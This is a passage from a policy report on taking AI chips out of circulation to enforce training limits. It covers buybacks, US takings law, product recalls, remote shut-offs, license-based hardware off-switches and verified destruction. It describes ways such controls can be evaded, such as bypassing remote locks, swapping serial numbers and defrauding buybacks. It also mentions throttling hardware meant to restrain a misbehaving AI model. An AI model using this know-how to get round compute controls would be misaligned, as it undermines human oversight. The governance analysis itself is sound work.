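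Congress closed the gap in December 2024 by letting the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion, to be repaid from an auction of radio frequencies. In 2025 the FCC could fund the approved costs in full, but many carriers were still working under extended deadlines five years after Congress passed the law. The owners were willing, mostly rural companies that had declared their equipment in order to be paid, and the delay came almost entirely from a budget that was too small.

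### What a million AI chips would cost

A new H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025, so a million at that price would cost $31 billion. Blackwell chips cost more each but less per unit of computing power. Temple 8's *The Architecture of the Future*, an investment newsletter, gives about $40,000 for Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip. A B200 provides roughly as much computing power as 2.3 H100s, so that is about $17,000 per H100-equivalent. A million H100-equivalents could cost as little as $17 billion if the owners of the newest chips were willing to sell.

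If the government paid a flat $31,000 per chip, it would mostly collect A100s, which do about a third of an H100's work, and it might overestimate the computing power it had removed by a factor of three. Paying by H100-equivalent fixes this, much as New Zealand's graded prices did. But owners may then get too little for their A100s to bother selling them, and Rahman found that A100s are among the best chips for training a model in secret.

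An owner who gives up a chip loses the income it would earn as well as its resale value. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts mid-October rental prices at $2.74 an hour in actual deals and $3.53 in advertisements. Suppose an owner rents out an H100 for 80 percent of the hours in a year at $2.74 and spends $4,000 a year on electricity, space and staff. The chip brings in about $19,200 a year, or $15,200 after these expenses. The table shows the total over four such years for different paths of the rent, with later income discounted by 10 percent a year.

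| Rent per hour over four years | Value of keeping one H100 | Value of keeping 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| $1.37 throughout | $18,000 | $18 billion |
| $2.74 at first, falling 20% a year | $33,000 | $33 billion |
| $2.74 throughout | $48,000 | $48 billion |
| $20 throughout | $430,000 | $430 billion |

Owners offered $31,000 per chip would sell if they expected rents to halve and stay there, be nearly indifferent if they expected rents to fall steadily by 20 percent a year, and refuse if they expected rents to stay the same. A government that wants to buy most of a million chips from willing sellers should probably budget closer to $50 billion than $31 billion.

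### How scarcity moves the price

The last row of the table uses a price from *why compute might get 10x more expensive*, an essay about what would follow if AI became much better at turning computing power into revenue. The essay presents this as a scenario rather than a forecast. However, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated in May that demand was growing faster than supply. The world's capacity to run models was growing about 3.4-fold a year, while demand, measured in the units of text that models process, was growing about 10-fold. If both trends continued, the ratio of demand to supply would nearly triple every year. Epoch AI calls its estimates highly uncertain, and its ranges for current supply and demand overlap.

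AI chip rents have both risen and fallen in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40 percent rise in H100 rents and a rush for available chips in the spring. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still described demand as exceeding supply in mid-November. By the end of that month, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden surplus, and The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* cites brokers who believe some startups rented too much.

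A government could buy most cheaply during such a surplus, although it would mainly get idle chips. That matters little if the aim is to shrink the stock that somebody could later use for a forbidden training run. Timing the purchase would be hard, since legislatures usually fix a budget long before the money is spent. If Congress voted $31 billion while rents were falling and chip prices doubled before the program opened, the money would buy half as many chips, and owners would have to wait for a second appropriation, as the carriers did.

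The buyback would also push up the price of the chips. Each chip that leaves the market makes the remaining ones slightly more valuable, so the last million would cost more than the first. The increase is small if the government buys 1 million of 20 million chips, but large if it wants most of them.

### Taking the money and buying newer chips

Unless the rules forbid it, a company that sells its old chips can order new ones. The $31 billion of public money paid for a million H100s would buy about 775,000 B200s at $40,000 each, which do the work of almost 1.8 million H100s. The sellers might have to wait for delivery, but their orders would encourage Nvidia and its suppliers to expand.

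A government could make owners who sell it their chips promise not to buy replacements for several years, or it could cap each owner's total, as New South Wales has done with guns. But a promise binds only the seller, and other companies could buy the new chips instead. If capacity grew 3.4-fold during 2026 from about 20 million H100-equivalents, the industry added roughly 48 million, or close to a million a week. Buying back a million would have offset about eight days of growth.

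Australia could accept owners replacing the rifles they gave up because the new ones were less dangerous. AI chips are usually replaced with faster ones, so a buyback meant to limit AI makes sense only alongside limits on new production.

### The holders who would not sell

A voluntary offer attracts the people who value the item least. With chips, these are cloud companies with spare capacity, startups that ordered too many and universities with aging machines. A Chinese company with smuggled H200s would have little reason to accept $31,000 per chip, because the unofficial Chinese price in late October was about $110,000.

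Paying the Chinese price for the 466,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates smugglers took in 2024 and 2025 would cost about $51 billion, and most of the money would go to people who had broken American rules. Unless the program checked each chip's history, a trader could also defraud the program by buying an H200 in Singapore at the ordinary price and selling it as one recovered from China, for a profit of tens of thousands of dollars.

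An amnesty would not help much in China, because American prosecutors can rarely reach a company there. The Commerce Department's May 2026 guidance already gives foreign data centers that hold restricted chips something close to an amnesty. Owners with no penalty to avoid have no reason to accept less than a chip's full value.

A developer that wants to train a forbidden model is the hardest holder to buy out. The 390 H100s needed for a 30-day run at the strictest proposed limit would cost only $12 million, so the developer could afford to turn down an offer many times higher. A voluntary buyback therefore cannot enforce such a limit at any price.

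Under an agreement, many lawful owners would have to declare or give up chips. Payment would give them a reason to come forward, as it did for the rural carriers, and inspectors would have one fewer chip to trace for each one turned in. At $31,000 each, buying all 3.36 million H100-equivalents that smaller and unidentified owners held at the end of 2025 would cost about $104 billion.

### Compulsory purchase under US law

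The US government can take private property for public use, but the Fifth Amendment requires it to pay "just compensation." In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about a program that took part of raisin growers' crops, the Supreme Court held that this requirement applies to movable goods as well as land. Courts usually set compensation at fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller, and generally do not add the owner's lost profits. A company that expected an H100 to earn it $48,000 would get about $31,000 if that was the market price.

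Forcing owners to sell would also limit the kind of price increases that hurt the Stinger program. In *United States v. Cors* (1949), a case about a tugboat the government took during the Second World War, the Supreme Court ruled that the government need not pay for a rise in value caused by its own special demand. The government would still owe the full market price if demand from AI companies, rather than its own, had raised the price of chips.

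The president could not simply order the chips handed over. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills without authority from Congress. The Defense Production Act, which presidents use to direct industry in emergencies, once included a general power to requisition goods, but that power lapsed in 1953. Congress would therefore probably have to pass a law and provide the money.

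A ban on using chips could be much cheaper than taking them. The Supreme Court wrote in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) that owners of movable goods should expect that new regulation might make their property worthless. A federal rule later ordered owners of bump stocks, devices that make rifles fire faster, to destroy or surrender them without payment, and in 2021 a federal appeals court rejected a claim for compensation. The Supreme Court struck down the rule in 2024 on the separate ground that the agency had misread the law. So Congress might owe owners little or nothing for a law against running more than 16 H100s outside a monitored site, though no court has ruled on a ban affecting hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of equipment. Owners would surely sue, and as in Canada, some would wait for the ruling before complying.

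The US government can already confiscate smuggled chips within its reach without paying, because federal law allows forfeiture of goods involved in export violations. In *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed a state to confiscate a car without compensating a co-owner who knew nothing of the crime committed in it. Malaysia and Singapore would have to act under their own laws to confiscate chips there, and many investment treaties promise foreign owners compensation.

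Compulsory purchase would be easiest in the United States, where the largest known owners are. The five largest held roughly 13.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Buying them at $17,000 to $31,000 each would cost Congress about $230 billion to $420 billion, not counting hardware the companies have added since.

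## Recalling or switching off products through their maker

A manufacturer recalling its products has advantages over a government. It has sales records, trained technicians and often a stock of replacements, and it normally pays for the recall itself. Some manufacturers can also disable a product remotely, so nobody has to collect it. How well either method works depends largely on how much the owner still needs the manufacturer after the sale.

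### How a recall works

A recall has four steps. For cars, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees them:

1. Trace. The manufacturer works out which items have the fault and who owns them.
2. Notify. It tells the owners about the danger and what to do.
3. Remedy. It repairs the item, replaces it or refunds the price.
4. Measure. It reports to the regulator how many items it has fixed.

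Each step loses some owners, and the losses multiply:

completion rate = share of owners reached × share who respond × share whose item is actually fixed

If each share is 80 percent, the completion rate is only 51 percent.

The rate is usually far lower for household goods. In 2017 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which regulates them in the United States, analyzed about 865 closed cases. Companies had corrected 65 percent of all the units, including those still in warehouses and shops (Williams, *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report*, 2018). Among goods that consumers had already bought, the rate was about 6 percent (CPSC, *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Transcripts 2018*, 2018).

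Consumers had expensive recalled products corrected more often than cheap ones: about 32 percent of those that cost $10,000 or more, compared with about 4 percent of those under $20. The rate for products between $1,000 and $4,999 was 15 percent, but it would have been about 33 percent without one badly performing recall of 1.6 million items. Above $1,000, a higher price does not seem to raise the correction rate much.

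Knowing who the owners were mattered more. When a company could contact nearly all its customers directly, about 50 percent took part in the recall, compared with 6 percent when it relied on a press release. Part of that gap may be due to the kinds of products whose makers keep customer lists. Two recalls of emergency transmitters, which people press to call for help, did especially well. The makers had their customers' contact details, and customers could easily see why a transmitter that might not work was a problem.

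CPSC found lower correction rates for products that its staff had judged more hazardous. This may be because companies report minor faults sooner, before the goods have spread. In three of the cases, people died after the recall was announced.

The 6 percent figure could be too low or too high. GAO's *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2020) notes that when a parent throws away a recalled fast-food toy, the danger is gone but the disposal is not counted as a correction. But CPSC counts a repair when the owner asks for a kit, even if the owner never installs it. Supervision was also uneven. Only 61 percent of companies had filed more than three-quarters of their monthly progress reports, and CPSC staff made 70 checks on one recall and 11 on another of similar size and risk.

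### Takata's airbags

Takata, a Japanese supplier, made airbag inflators with a propellant that breaks down in heat and humidity. A degraded inflator can burst in a crash and throw metal at the people in the car. These inflators have killed at least 28 people in the United States and injured more than 400 since 2009, according to Claims Journal's *Honda, Toyota Recalling 1.6 Million Vehicles Over Takata Airbag Rupture Risk* (2026).

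Repairs started slowly. In November 2014, Honda and Toyota each reported that less than 6 percent of their recalled cars had new inflators, according to Insurance Journal's *8 Million Cars Recalled for Air Bags; Only 6% Repaired* (2014). Takata warned that extending the recall nationwide could lead to deaths by worsening a parts shortage. By September 2017, 20 million of 31.5 million recalled vehicles, or 64 percent, still needed repairs, Insurance Journal (2017) reported.

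By January 2021 carmakers had repaired or otherwise accounted for about 50 million of 67 million inflators, or 75 percent, according to NHTSA's *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls* (2021). NHTSA counts inflators, and many cars have two, though some reports give 67 million as the number of vehicles. In February 2026, Digital Dealer's *CARFAX* (2026) reported that more than 5 million American vehicles still had a defective airbag, over a decade after the recall went nationwide.

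The cars' age was a large part of the problem. Manufacturers often lose track of a car's owner when it is resold, and door-to-door canvassers confirmed in 2018 that the owner records were unreliable. Even so, NHTSA says the Takata recalls did far better than other recalls of older vehicles.

Stronger warnings and more accurate owner addresses both helped raise repair rates. The rate for 2006 Ford Rangers that owners had been told not to drive rose from 6 percent in January 2018 to 82 percent in October, and the rate for the riskiest Hondas, from model years 2001 to 2003, reached 96 percent (NHTSA). NHTSA reports that letters from state motor vehicle departments doubled, and sometimes tripled, repair rates for high-risk vehicles in Florida, Louisiana, New York and Virginia. In 2026, after replacing more than 6.6 million inflators, Fiat Chrysler extended its "do not drive" warning to all of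 its roughly 225,000 unrepaired vehicles (NHTSA's *FCA Issues "Do Not Drive" Warning for All Vehicles*).

On December 1, 2026, Eric Green, trustee of a compensation fund for Takata's victims, asked officials in 56 states and territories to refuse to renew a car's registration, pass it at inspection or transfer its ownership until its recalled airbag is repaired. EconoTimes' *Takata Fund Trustee Urges States To Require Recall Completion* (2026) names no state that has adopted the idea. A similar rule for AI chips could require a registry check before any resale or service contract. It would work on lawful owners, who need the paperwork, but not on smugglers.

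A recall can also grow after it seems settled. All 28 deaths involved inflators without a drying agent, so inflators with one seemed safer. In November 2026 Honda and Toyota recalled about 1.6 million vehicles whose inflators contain a drying agent, after tests and computer models showed that some of these inflators might also degrade. Claims Journal reports that Toyota does not expect replacement parts until early 2027.

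### Samsung's Galaxy Note 7

Samsung recalled the Galaxy Note 7 in September 2016 because its batteries were catching fire, and again in October when replacement phones caught fire too. Owners worldwide returned about 2.7 million of 3.06 million phones, according to PhoneArena's *Galaxy Note 7 return rate hits 90%*.

In the United States, where the recall covered about 1.9 million phones, owners had returned 85 percent by early November (Weiss 2016, *Samsung*). Samsung then sent out an update that limited the battery to a 60 percent charge, and in December it announced another that would stop the phones from charging at all. By then the return rate was above 93 percent, according to Samsung, and it reached 96 percent about four months after the recall began. The 85 percent that VentureBeat gives as the rate before the December announcement appears to be the November figure.

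The update that stopped the phones from charging can therefore explain at most about three percentage points of the returns. Most owners had sent their phones back for other reasons. They had bought them only weeks earlier, their phone companies knew who they were, and they could get a full refund or another phone. The US government had also banned the Note 7 from flights.

The update mattered more for the phones that were never returned. With 96 percent returned, about 76,000 were still missing, and most of them would have become useless once they received the update, though any that stayed offline would have kept charging. Samsung could not do this alone, because American phone companies control the updates their customers get. Verizon at first refused to send this one, saying customers with no other phone would be unable to call for help, and released it only in January.

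### Intel's Pentium chip

The closest precedent for recalling a chip is Intel's replacement of its Pentium processor, which sometimes made small errors in division. Intel had known about the flaw since the summer of 1994 but thought it too rare to disclose. A mathematics professor, Thomas Nicely, publicized it that November. Intel first offered replacements only to people who could show that the flaw might affect their work. IBM then stopped shipping Pentium computers, saying that errors could occur as often as every 24 days, while Intel estimated once in 27,000 years. On December 20 Intel gave in and offered a new chip to anyone who asked.

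Few owners asked for a replacement. Hill (1995), in *Computers*, reported the following April that industry executives estimated the share at 1 to 3 percent for consumers and about 25 percent for corporate machines. The overall rate was below 10 percent, or roughly half a million of 5.5 million computers. Companies owned less than a third of the machines but seem to have accounted for at least 80 percent of the returned chips.

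The difference was partly due to convenience. Intel's service companies would visit customers with ten or more Pentium machines, while most consumers had to swap the chip themselves or take the computer to a service center. Large companies also had technical staff to deal with such problems, and more to lose from a calculation error. Most home users never saw the flaw and evidently decided fixing it was not worth the trouble.

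Intel took a $475 million charge to cover the replacements and write off flawed stock, according to its 1994 annual report. About half the charge was for an estimated 1.5 million unshipped chips, which Intel moved to a warehouse. The unsold chips were by far the easiest to secure, as were the centrifuge parts that Libya still had in crates.

| Recall | Share of items in owners' hands returned or repaired | Main influence |
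|---|---|---|
| Typical US consumer recall | About 6%; about 50% with direct notice | Whether the company knew who its customers were |
| Takata airbags | Under 6% for Honda and Toyota in 2014; about 75% of all inflators by 2021, including those otherwise accounted for | Old cars with new owners, and a shortage of parts |
| Galaxy Note 7, United States | 96% in about four months | New phones, known owners, full refunds and a flight ban |
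| Intel Pentium | Under 10% in about four months; about 25% for companies | Owners did not notice the fault |

Lawful owners of AI chips resemble the companies in the Pentium recall. They have technical staff, hold many identical chips and are easy for Nvidia to contact. But those companies kept three-quarters of their recalled Pentiums even though Intel offered a better chip for free. An H200 works perfectly well for its owner, so a recall that offered nothing as good in return would probably do worse. Without a legal order, it would rely on owners donating their chips.

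### Switching off what nobody has returned

A remote shut-off does not need the holder's cooperation, at least in principle. Three recent cases show what it needs instead.

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, has no license to operate in Myanmar, but criminals there used it to run online scams from fortified compounds near the Thai border. In October 2025 SpaceX said it had disabled more than 2,500 terminals near suspected scam centers. A Starlink terminal works only with SpaceX's satellites, and the network needs its approximate location to connect it. SpaceX could therefore disable terminals remotely. It chose them partly by location, so an ordinary household or clinic near a compound could have lost its connection too. SpaceX gave no figures for terminals disabled by mistake or for those it missed in the compounds.

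In Ukraine, SpaceX could not use location to tell Russian-held terminals from Ukrainian ones, because both armies were using Starlink along the same front line. Russian forces had obtained terminals through other countries and begun fitting them to attack drones. In early February 2026, Ukraine and SpaceX first restricted terminals that were moving quickly, as drones do, and then introduced a list of approved terminals. Civilians, companies and military units had to register theirs, and SpaceX cut off the rest. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defense minister, described the effect on Russian command as a catastrophe.

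He also acknowledged that some Ukrainian units had lost their connections because they had not registered privately bought terminals in time. A list like this shuts off every unregistered terminal, including enemy terminals that nobody has identified and friendly ones whose users failed to register. It also gives the enemy a reason to get onto the list, and Ukrainian officials soon warned that Russia was pressing the families of prisoners of war to register terminals on its behalf.

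Remote locks built into farm machines can make them unusable after theft. In spring 2022, Russian soldiers took 27 combines, tractors and other machines, worth almost $5 million, from a John Deere dealer in the occupied city of Melitopol. CNN reported that the thieves took some of them more than 1,100 kilometers to Chechnya but could not start them because someone had locked them remotely. The dealer could also track the machines by GPS.

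There were no reports of machines locked by mistake, which is unsurprising because the dealer knew which ones it had lost. But CNN's source said the thieves seemed to have found people to help them get around the lock, and could sell the machines for parts anyway. In August that year, a security researcher known as Sick Codes showed how to take control of the touchscreen computer in a John Deere tractor, given physical access to it. Thieves who cut off the machines' mobile connection before anybody sent the lock command might have avoided being locked out.

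### What an AI chip still needs from its maker

Nvidia has no connection to the chips it sells like the one Starlink has to its terminals. A customer can download the driver, the software that lets a computer use the chip, and then disconnect the machine from the internet for good. For recent chips, much of the firmware comes with the driver, so the operator also decides when to update it. The table shows what would happen if Nvidia withdrew each kind of support.

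| What the owner gets from Nvidia | If Nvidia stops providing it |
|---|---|
| Drivers and firmware | Installed versions keep working, but newer AI software may eventually stop supporting them |
| Paid software licenses | Some optional packages slow down or stop; the chip still computes |
| Repairs and spare parts | The cluster shrinks slowly |
| New chips | The owner cannot expand or upgrade |

Software licensing offers a small precedent for remote control. Nvidia's software for dividing one chip among several virtual machines slows down if it cannot find a valid license. However, customers can run the license server on their own network, and those who do not need to divide a chip can use it without this software.

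Withholding parts would take years to have much effect. At the failure rate of 0.45 percent a year found at one American supercomputing center, a cluster of 1,000 chips would lose about 23 in five years, so its owner could buy enough spares in advance. Network equipment, power supplies and cooling systems also fail, but other companies make many of those parts. Other companies also repair Nvidia's chips. In July 2025 Reuters found about a dozen small companies in Shenzhen repairing Nvidia chips that the United States had banned from export, one of which handled up to 500 a month.

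Stopping driver updates would hurt owners more over time, especially those who wanted to run the latest models with ordinary software. But a large Chinese developer has engineers who can adapt new software to an old driver, and a secret training project could use the same software from start to finish. An isolated cluster keeps running because it needs nothing from outside the building except electricity.

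Nvidia could in theory send connected customers an update that disabled their chips, but, like a tracking update, it would miss holders who refused to install it. After such an update, even honest customers might stop accepting others, including security fixes.

### The dispute over kill switches

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia on July 31, 2025, about two weeks after Washington agreed to let H20 sales resume. It told the company to explain alleged "backdoor" security risks in the chip and to provide supporting documents. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for tracking features, and claims by American experts that Nvidia's chips could already be located and shut down remotely. It published no evidence that the H20 could be tracked or shut down in this way.

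Nvidia answered on August 5 with a blog post by its chief security officer, David Reber, titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." (as quoted by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund). Reber argued that no chip should have such features, because hackers and hostile states would find and exploit any secret control. He compared a built-in kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. The dealer in Melitopol had a similar remote lock, but used it against thieves rather than customers.

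The post also distinguished hardware backdoors from optional software that the user controls, such as a phone's remote wipe. The distinction is reasonable, but allowing only user-controlled software rules out controls that the user can't turn off, which are the only kind that would work against a holder who wants to keep a smuggled chip.

Nvidia denied that its chips had a hidden switch, but in August 2025 Chinese officials still discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia reportedly told suppliers to pause work on it. Security may not have been the only reason, because Beijing also wanted to promote Chinese chips. But Beijing could raise the suspicion with little effort, and Nvidia had no easy way to prove that a chip with about 80 billion transistors contained no such switch.

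The sponsors of the Chip Security Act, which mainly concerns location checks, tried to keep the dispute away from their bill. According to the text that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes, nothing in the bill may be read as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism." The organization, which supports the bill, says this forbids kill switches, but the quoted words only stop the government from claiming that the act requires one. A manufacturer could still add a kill switch, and a later Congress could still demand one. Foster's planned bill, which would require a license to operate advanced chips, could include such a demand.

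### Chips that stop unless someone renews them

Engineers who want a switch that works on a hidden cluster have turned the problem around. As Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, explains, nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded, disconnected and in an unknown place. A chip can instead stop by itself unless it keeps receiving permission to run. Petrie's design would build thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, into each chip, and each block would control some piece of logic the chip needs. The process has five steps:

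1. When the chip is switched on, each block has a usage allowance of zero, so the logic it controls does not work.
2. The block generates a random number, and the chip's owner passes it to the authorizer, which might be a regulator or a group of governments.
3. The authorizer signs a license for that number with a secret key and sends it back.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key wired into the chip and adds to its allowance.
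5. Each operation uses up some of the allowance, and the block stops again when it reaches zero.

The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old license. Because the chip holds only the public key, an attacker who takes it apart finds no secret that would let them forge licenses. The chip does not need an internet connection, since someone could carry the numbers and licenses in and out on a storage device.

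Petrie argues for using so many blocks mainly because they reverse attackers' usual advantage. A hacker normally needs to find only one weakness, but here an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic beside them, then repeat this on the next chip. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 percent of an H100's 80 billion.

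The allowance would also act like the relocation locks on machine tools. A smuggler has to unplug a chip to move it, which would reset the allowance to zero, so he would need a new license to use it. The authorizer's checks on applicants are therefore very important, because a front company that can get past an export license check might get past these too, just as Russian forces tried to register terminals through Ukrainian families.

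Offline licensing is a simpler version of the idea. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a scheme from the research organization RAND in which a chip falls to 1 percent of its normal performance when its license expires. The scheme resembles Intel On Demand, which lets customers pay to unlock features already built into their processors.

A license has to expire quickly to be useful against a banned training run. A group of 390 H100s can complete the smallest banned run in 30 days, so a month-long license would allow the whole run. With a one-week license, it would take about 1,670 H100s to finish before the license expired.

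### Why the switch comes too late for today's chips

Nobody can add security blocks to an H100 that has already left the factory. Ansari says built-in off-switches still need research and development, and cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. If the companies started in January 2027, the chips would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

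Locked chips would gradually become most of the world's stock. If total capacity kept growing 3.4-fold a year, the chips that existed when locked chips first went on sale would make up 29 percent of capacity a year later and about 3 percent after three years. This would help a great deal with export controls, because smugglers most want the newest chips, but it would do little for a strict limit on training, which depends on how many old chips remain.

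Firmware would be the nearest thing to a retrofit. Existing H100s have counters that record how much work the chip has done, and Ansari reports that these could enforce a limit set by a license. But Nvidia designed them to help find faults, not to resist tampering, so Ansari considers this the weakest option against a determined holder. Petrie also proposed a firmware off-switch, which he now describes as the quickest to deploy but more vulnerable to physical attack. Firmware would suit a country that had agreed to a retrofit and admitted inspectors.

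### Whether chips should have off-switches

An expiring license could make smuggled chips harmless without anyone finding them, whereas every other method requires locating the chips or persuading the holder to cooperate. A buyer in Shenzhen would also pay much less for a server that might stop working within a week, so smuggling would become less profitable even before the first chip shut down. Petrie suggests that governments could also use these licenses to stop a common way of training AI within days if a developer discovered that it produced dangerous models.

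Whoever controls the licenses could abuse that control. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Elon Musk had ordered Starlink coverage cut in parts of Ukraine during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in 2022, and that troops had lost contact as a result. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Even if the report was wrong, Ukraine had to depend on one company's decision in the middle of a battle. A country that ran its hospitals and power grid on licensed chips would be even more exposed, which is why Ansari considers remote disabling politically speculative as well as technically unfinished.

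Petrie proposes requiring several independent parties to sign each license, so that none could use the keys alone. This protects better against a rogue authorizer than against a deadlock. If every government had to sign, any one could shut down everyone's chips by refusing, and if a majority were enough, that majority could shut down the other governments' chips. Ansari notes that nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail.

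A hacker who stole the signing keys could issue unlimited licenses, which would make the switch useless. Destroying every copy of the keys could disable the chips permanently. Petrie recommends keeping backups of the keys in different places and using separate keys for separate batches of chips. He would also make licenses last for several days, so that an interrupted connection would not stop a data center immediately. But a chip's allowance would go back to zero if it lost power, so a power cut followed by a network failure could leave a data center with working chips that it could not start.

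Ordinary mistakes would probably be more common than attacks. If each of the world's roughly 20 million AI chips needed a new license every day, and one renewal in 10,000 failed, about 2,000 chips would stop every day. In July 2025, a fault in Starlink's own software caused a worldwide outage of about two and a half hours, and Ukrainian forces lost their connections.

Slowing a chip instead of stopping it would make mistakes less harmful. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, point out that a complete shutdown also stops harmless work on the same chip. In their simulation of an A100, restricting parts of the memory system cut the speed of some AI calculations by up to 80 percent, with very little extra circuitry. Their aim was to restrain a misbehaving AI model, so they assumed that nobody could alter the hardware, but a smuggler with physical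 access to the chip might be able to. Their design, like Petrie's, would have to be built in at the factory.

Lost sales are harder to predict. Foreign customers who dislike the switch might buy Chinese chips instead, and the H20 dispute suggests that suspicion alone is enough to lose Nvidia business in China. But buyers elsewhere have fewer good alternatives while demand exceeds supply, and the US government might approve more exports if it could withdraw permission later. Some buyers might accept an expiring license in exchange for chips they could not otherwise get, as Starlink customers accept that the company can disconnect them. Buyers would also feel less betrayed by an off-switch they knew about when they signed the contract than by one added in an update.

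## Destroying hardware, letting it wear out and proving nothing is left

A government that has recovered dangerous hardware still has to make it unusable, record what it destroyed and work out whether the holder kept anything.

### Turning warheads into reactor fuel

The largest destruction of bomb material so far took place through a commercial sale. In 1993 Russia agreed to dilute 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium (HEU) from dismantled warheads and sell the diluted uranium to the United States as reactor fuel over 20 years. Russian technicians cut the metal into shavings, turned it into uranium hexafluoride gas and mixed it with gas containing about 1.5 percent U-235. The last shipment reached Baltimore in December 2013.

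The 500 tonnes of HEU became about 14,450 tonnes of fuel. If the HEU was 90 percent U-235, the fuel averaged about 4.6 percent, a normal level for a power reactor. Instruments on the pipes at the Russian plants measured the flow and enrichment of the gas. American monitors could visit the plants up to 24 times a year, but they did not watch Russia take the warheads apart.

American officials counted the 500 tonnes as 20,000 warheads, at 25 kilograms each. Independent estimates put Russia's remaining HEU at about 680 tonnes, so the program eliminated roughly 42 percent of the stock. The agreement did not oblige Russia to declare the rest. Completeness mattered little, because the aim was to shrink a huge stockpile and protect it from theft while Russia was short of money.

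The work was also easy to pay for, because the American company that bought the fuel resold it to power companies. For much of the period, the fuel supplied about a tenth of American electricity. Shredded AI chips are worth only their scrap metal, so whoever orders the destruction bears the full loss.

### Destroying chemical weapons under supervision

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, requires its members to declare and destroy all their chemical weapons. It defines destruction as a process that converts the chemicals, essentially irreversibly, into a form unsuitable for weapons and makes the munitions permanently unusable. Members may choose the method, but they may not dump the weapons at sea, bury them or burn them in open pits.

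The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, checks each stage:

1. The member declares what it holds and where.
2. Inspectors compare the stock with the declaration and put seals on it.
3. Inspectors stay at the destruction plant while it runs, counting munitions and sampling the chemicals.
4. The OPCW confirms the amount destroyed and subtracts it from the declared total.

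Eight countries declared a total of about 72,300 tonnes of chemical agents. Russia finished destroying its roughly 40,000 tonnes in 2017. The United States finished destroying its almost 28,000 tonnes in July 2023, 16 years after the original deadline. Much of the delay came from the danger of the work. Old munitions leaked, and opposition to incinerators in Colorado and Kentucky led Congress to require other methods there.

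The convention also covers the factories. Scher and colleagues note that members declared 97 production facilities and have verifiably destroyed most of them. Members converted some of the others to peaceful production under inspection.

### What destroying a chip would involve

Destroying AI chips would be much faster. A million H100s in eight-chip servers weigh about 16,000 tonnes. One industrial shredder running day and night at two tonnes an hour could shred them in about 11 months. Shredding only the circuit boards that carry the chips would take far less time. Nobody has to neutralize a poison, and recyclers already know how to handle the metal.

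Making sure that the right chips went into the shredder would be harder. An owner could hand over a dummy, or put a working chip's serial number on a dead one and keep the working chip. Before destroying a working H100, inspectors could send it a random number to sign with its secret key, as in a location check. A dead chip cannot sign anything, so inspectors would have to open or X-ray it and compare its serial number with the maker's records.

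Broken chips also have some value to a cheat. The fault is often in a cheap part on the board rather than in the processor, and repair shops in Shenzhen fix such faults. Someone with two dead boards may be able to build one that works. In 2023, Chinese workshops were moving processors and memory from Nvidia gaming cards onto boards better suited to AI servers.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues treats broken, surplus and retired chips as working ones until its technical body has certified their destruction. Owners could not sell salvaged parts without permission. They could not destroy chips without supervision, because inspectors could not tell unsupervised destruction from diversion.

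This rule would create a lot of routine work. If chips failed at 0.45 percent a year, the rate found at one American supercomputing center, a world stock of 20 million would produce about 250 dead chips a day to collect and certify. Owners also retire many working chips.

Companies that dispose of old computers already issue destruction certificates, mostly for hard drives, but a certificate is only reliable if the company is. In 2022 Morgan Stanley paid a $35 million penalty after US regulators found that it had hired a moving company with no experience in destroying data to dispose of old drives and servers. The moving company sold thousands of the devices, some with customer data still on them, and they later appeared on an auction site. The bank recovered only a small share of them. A chip program would need inspectors to watch the chips being destroyed, as OPCW inspectors do at chemical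 weapons destruction plants.

### Checking South Africa's books

Certificates record what a holder gave up, but inspectors also need to know whether it gave up everything. The IAEA calls this completeness, as distinct from correctness, which means that what the holder declared is accurate. The agency's best-known success in verifying completeness was in South Africa.

South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and declared its nuclear material soon afterward. It had already dismantled its six bombs but did not admit to them until March 1993. Inspectors had to decide whether the HEU it declared, most of which it still has, was all it had ever made.

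The country's HEU had come from one pilot enrichment plant near Pretoria, which closed in 1990. An enrichment plant splits natural uranium into a small enriched product and a large amount of depleted waste, called tails. The amount of U-235 going in has to equal the amount coming out:

U-235 in product = U-235 in feed − U-235 in tails − losses in the plant

Inspectors could therefore work out how much HEU the plant should have made, but at first their figure did not match the declaration. The inspectors and the plant's operators then went through years of daily operating records and rechecked the tails. In 1993 the IAEA concluded that the declared amount was consistent with what the plant could have produced. Weapons specialists also checked the dismantling records, and inspectors watched South Africa fill in two test shafts in the Kalahari desert.

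"Consistent with" is weaker than "equal to," because a small measurement error across a large amount of tails can amount to many kilograms of U-235. Suppose a plant took in 400 tonnes of natural uranium and left 399 tonnes of tails. If the tails contained 0.44 percent U-235 instead of the recorded 0.45 percent, the plant would have made about 40 kilograms more U-235 in its product than recorded, which exceeds the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kilograms.

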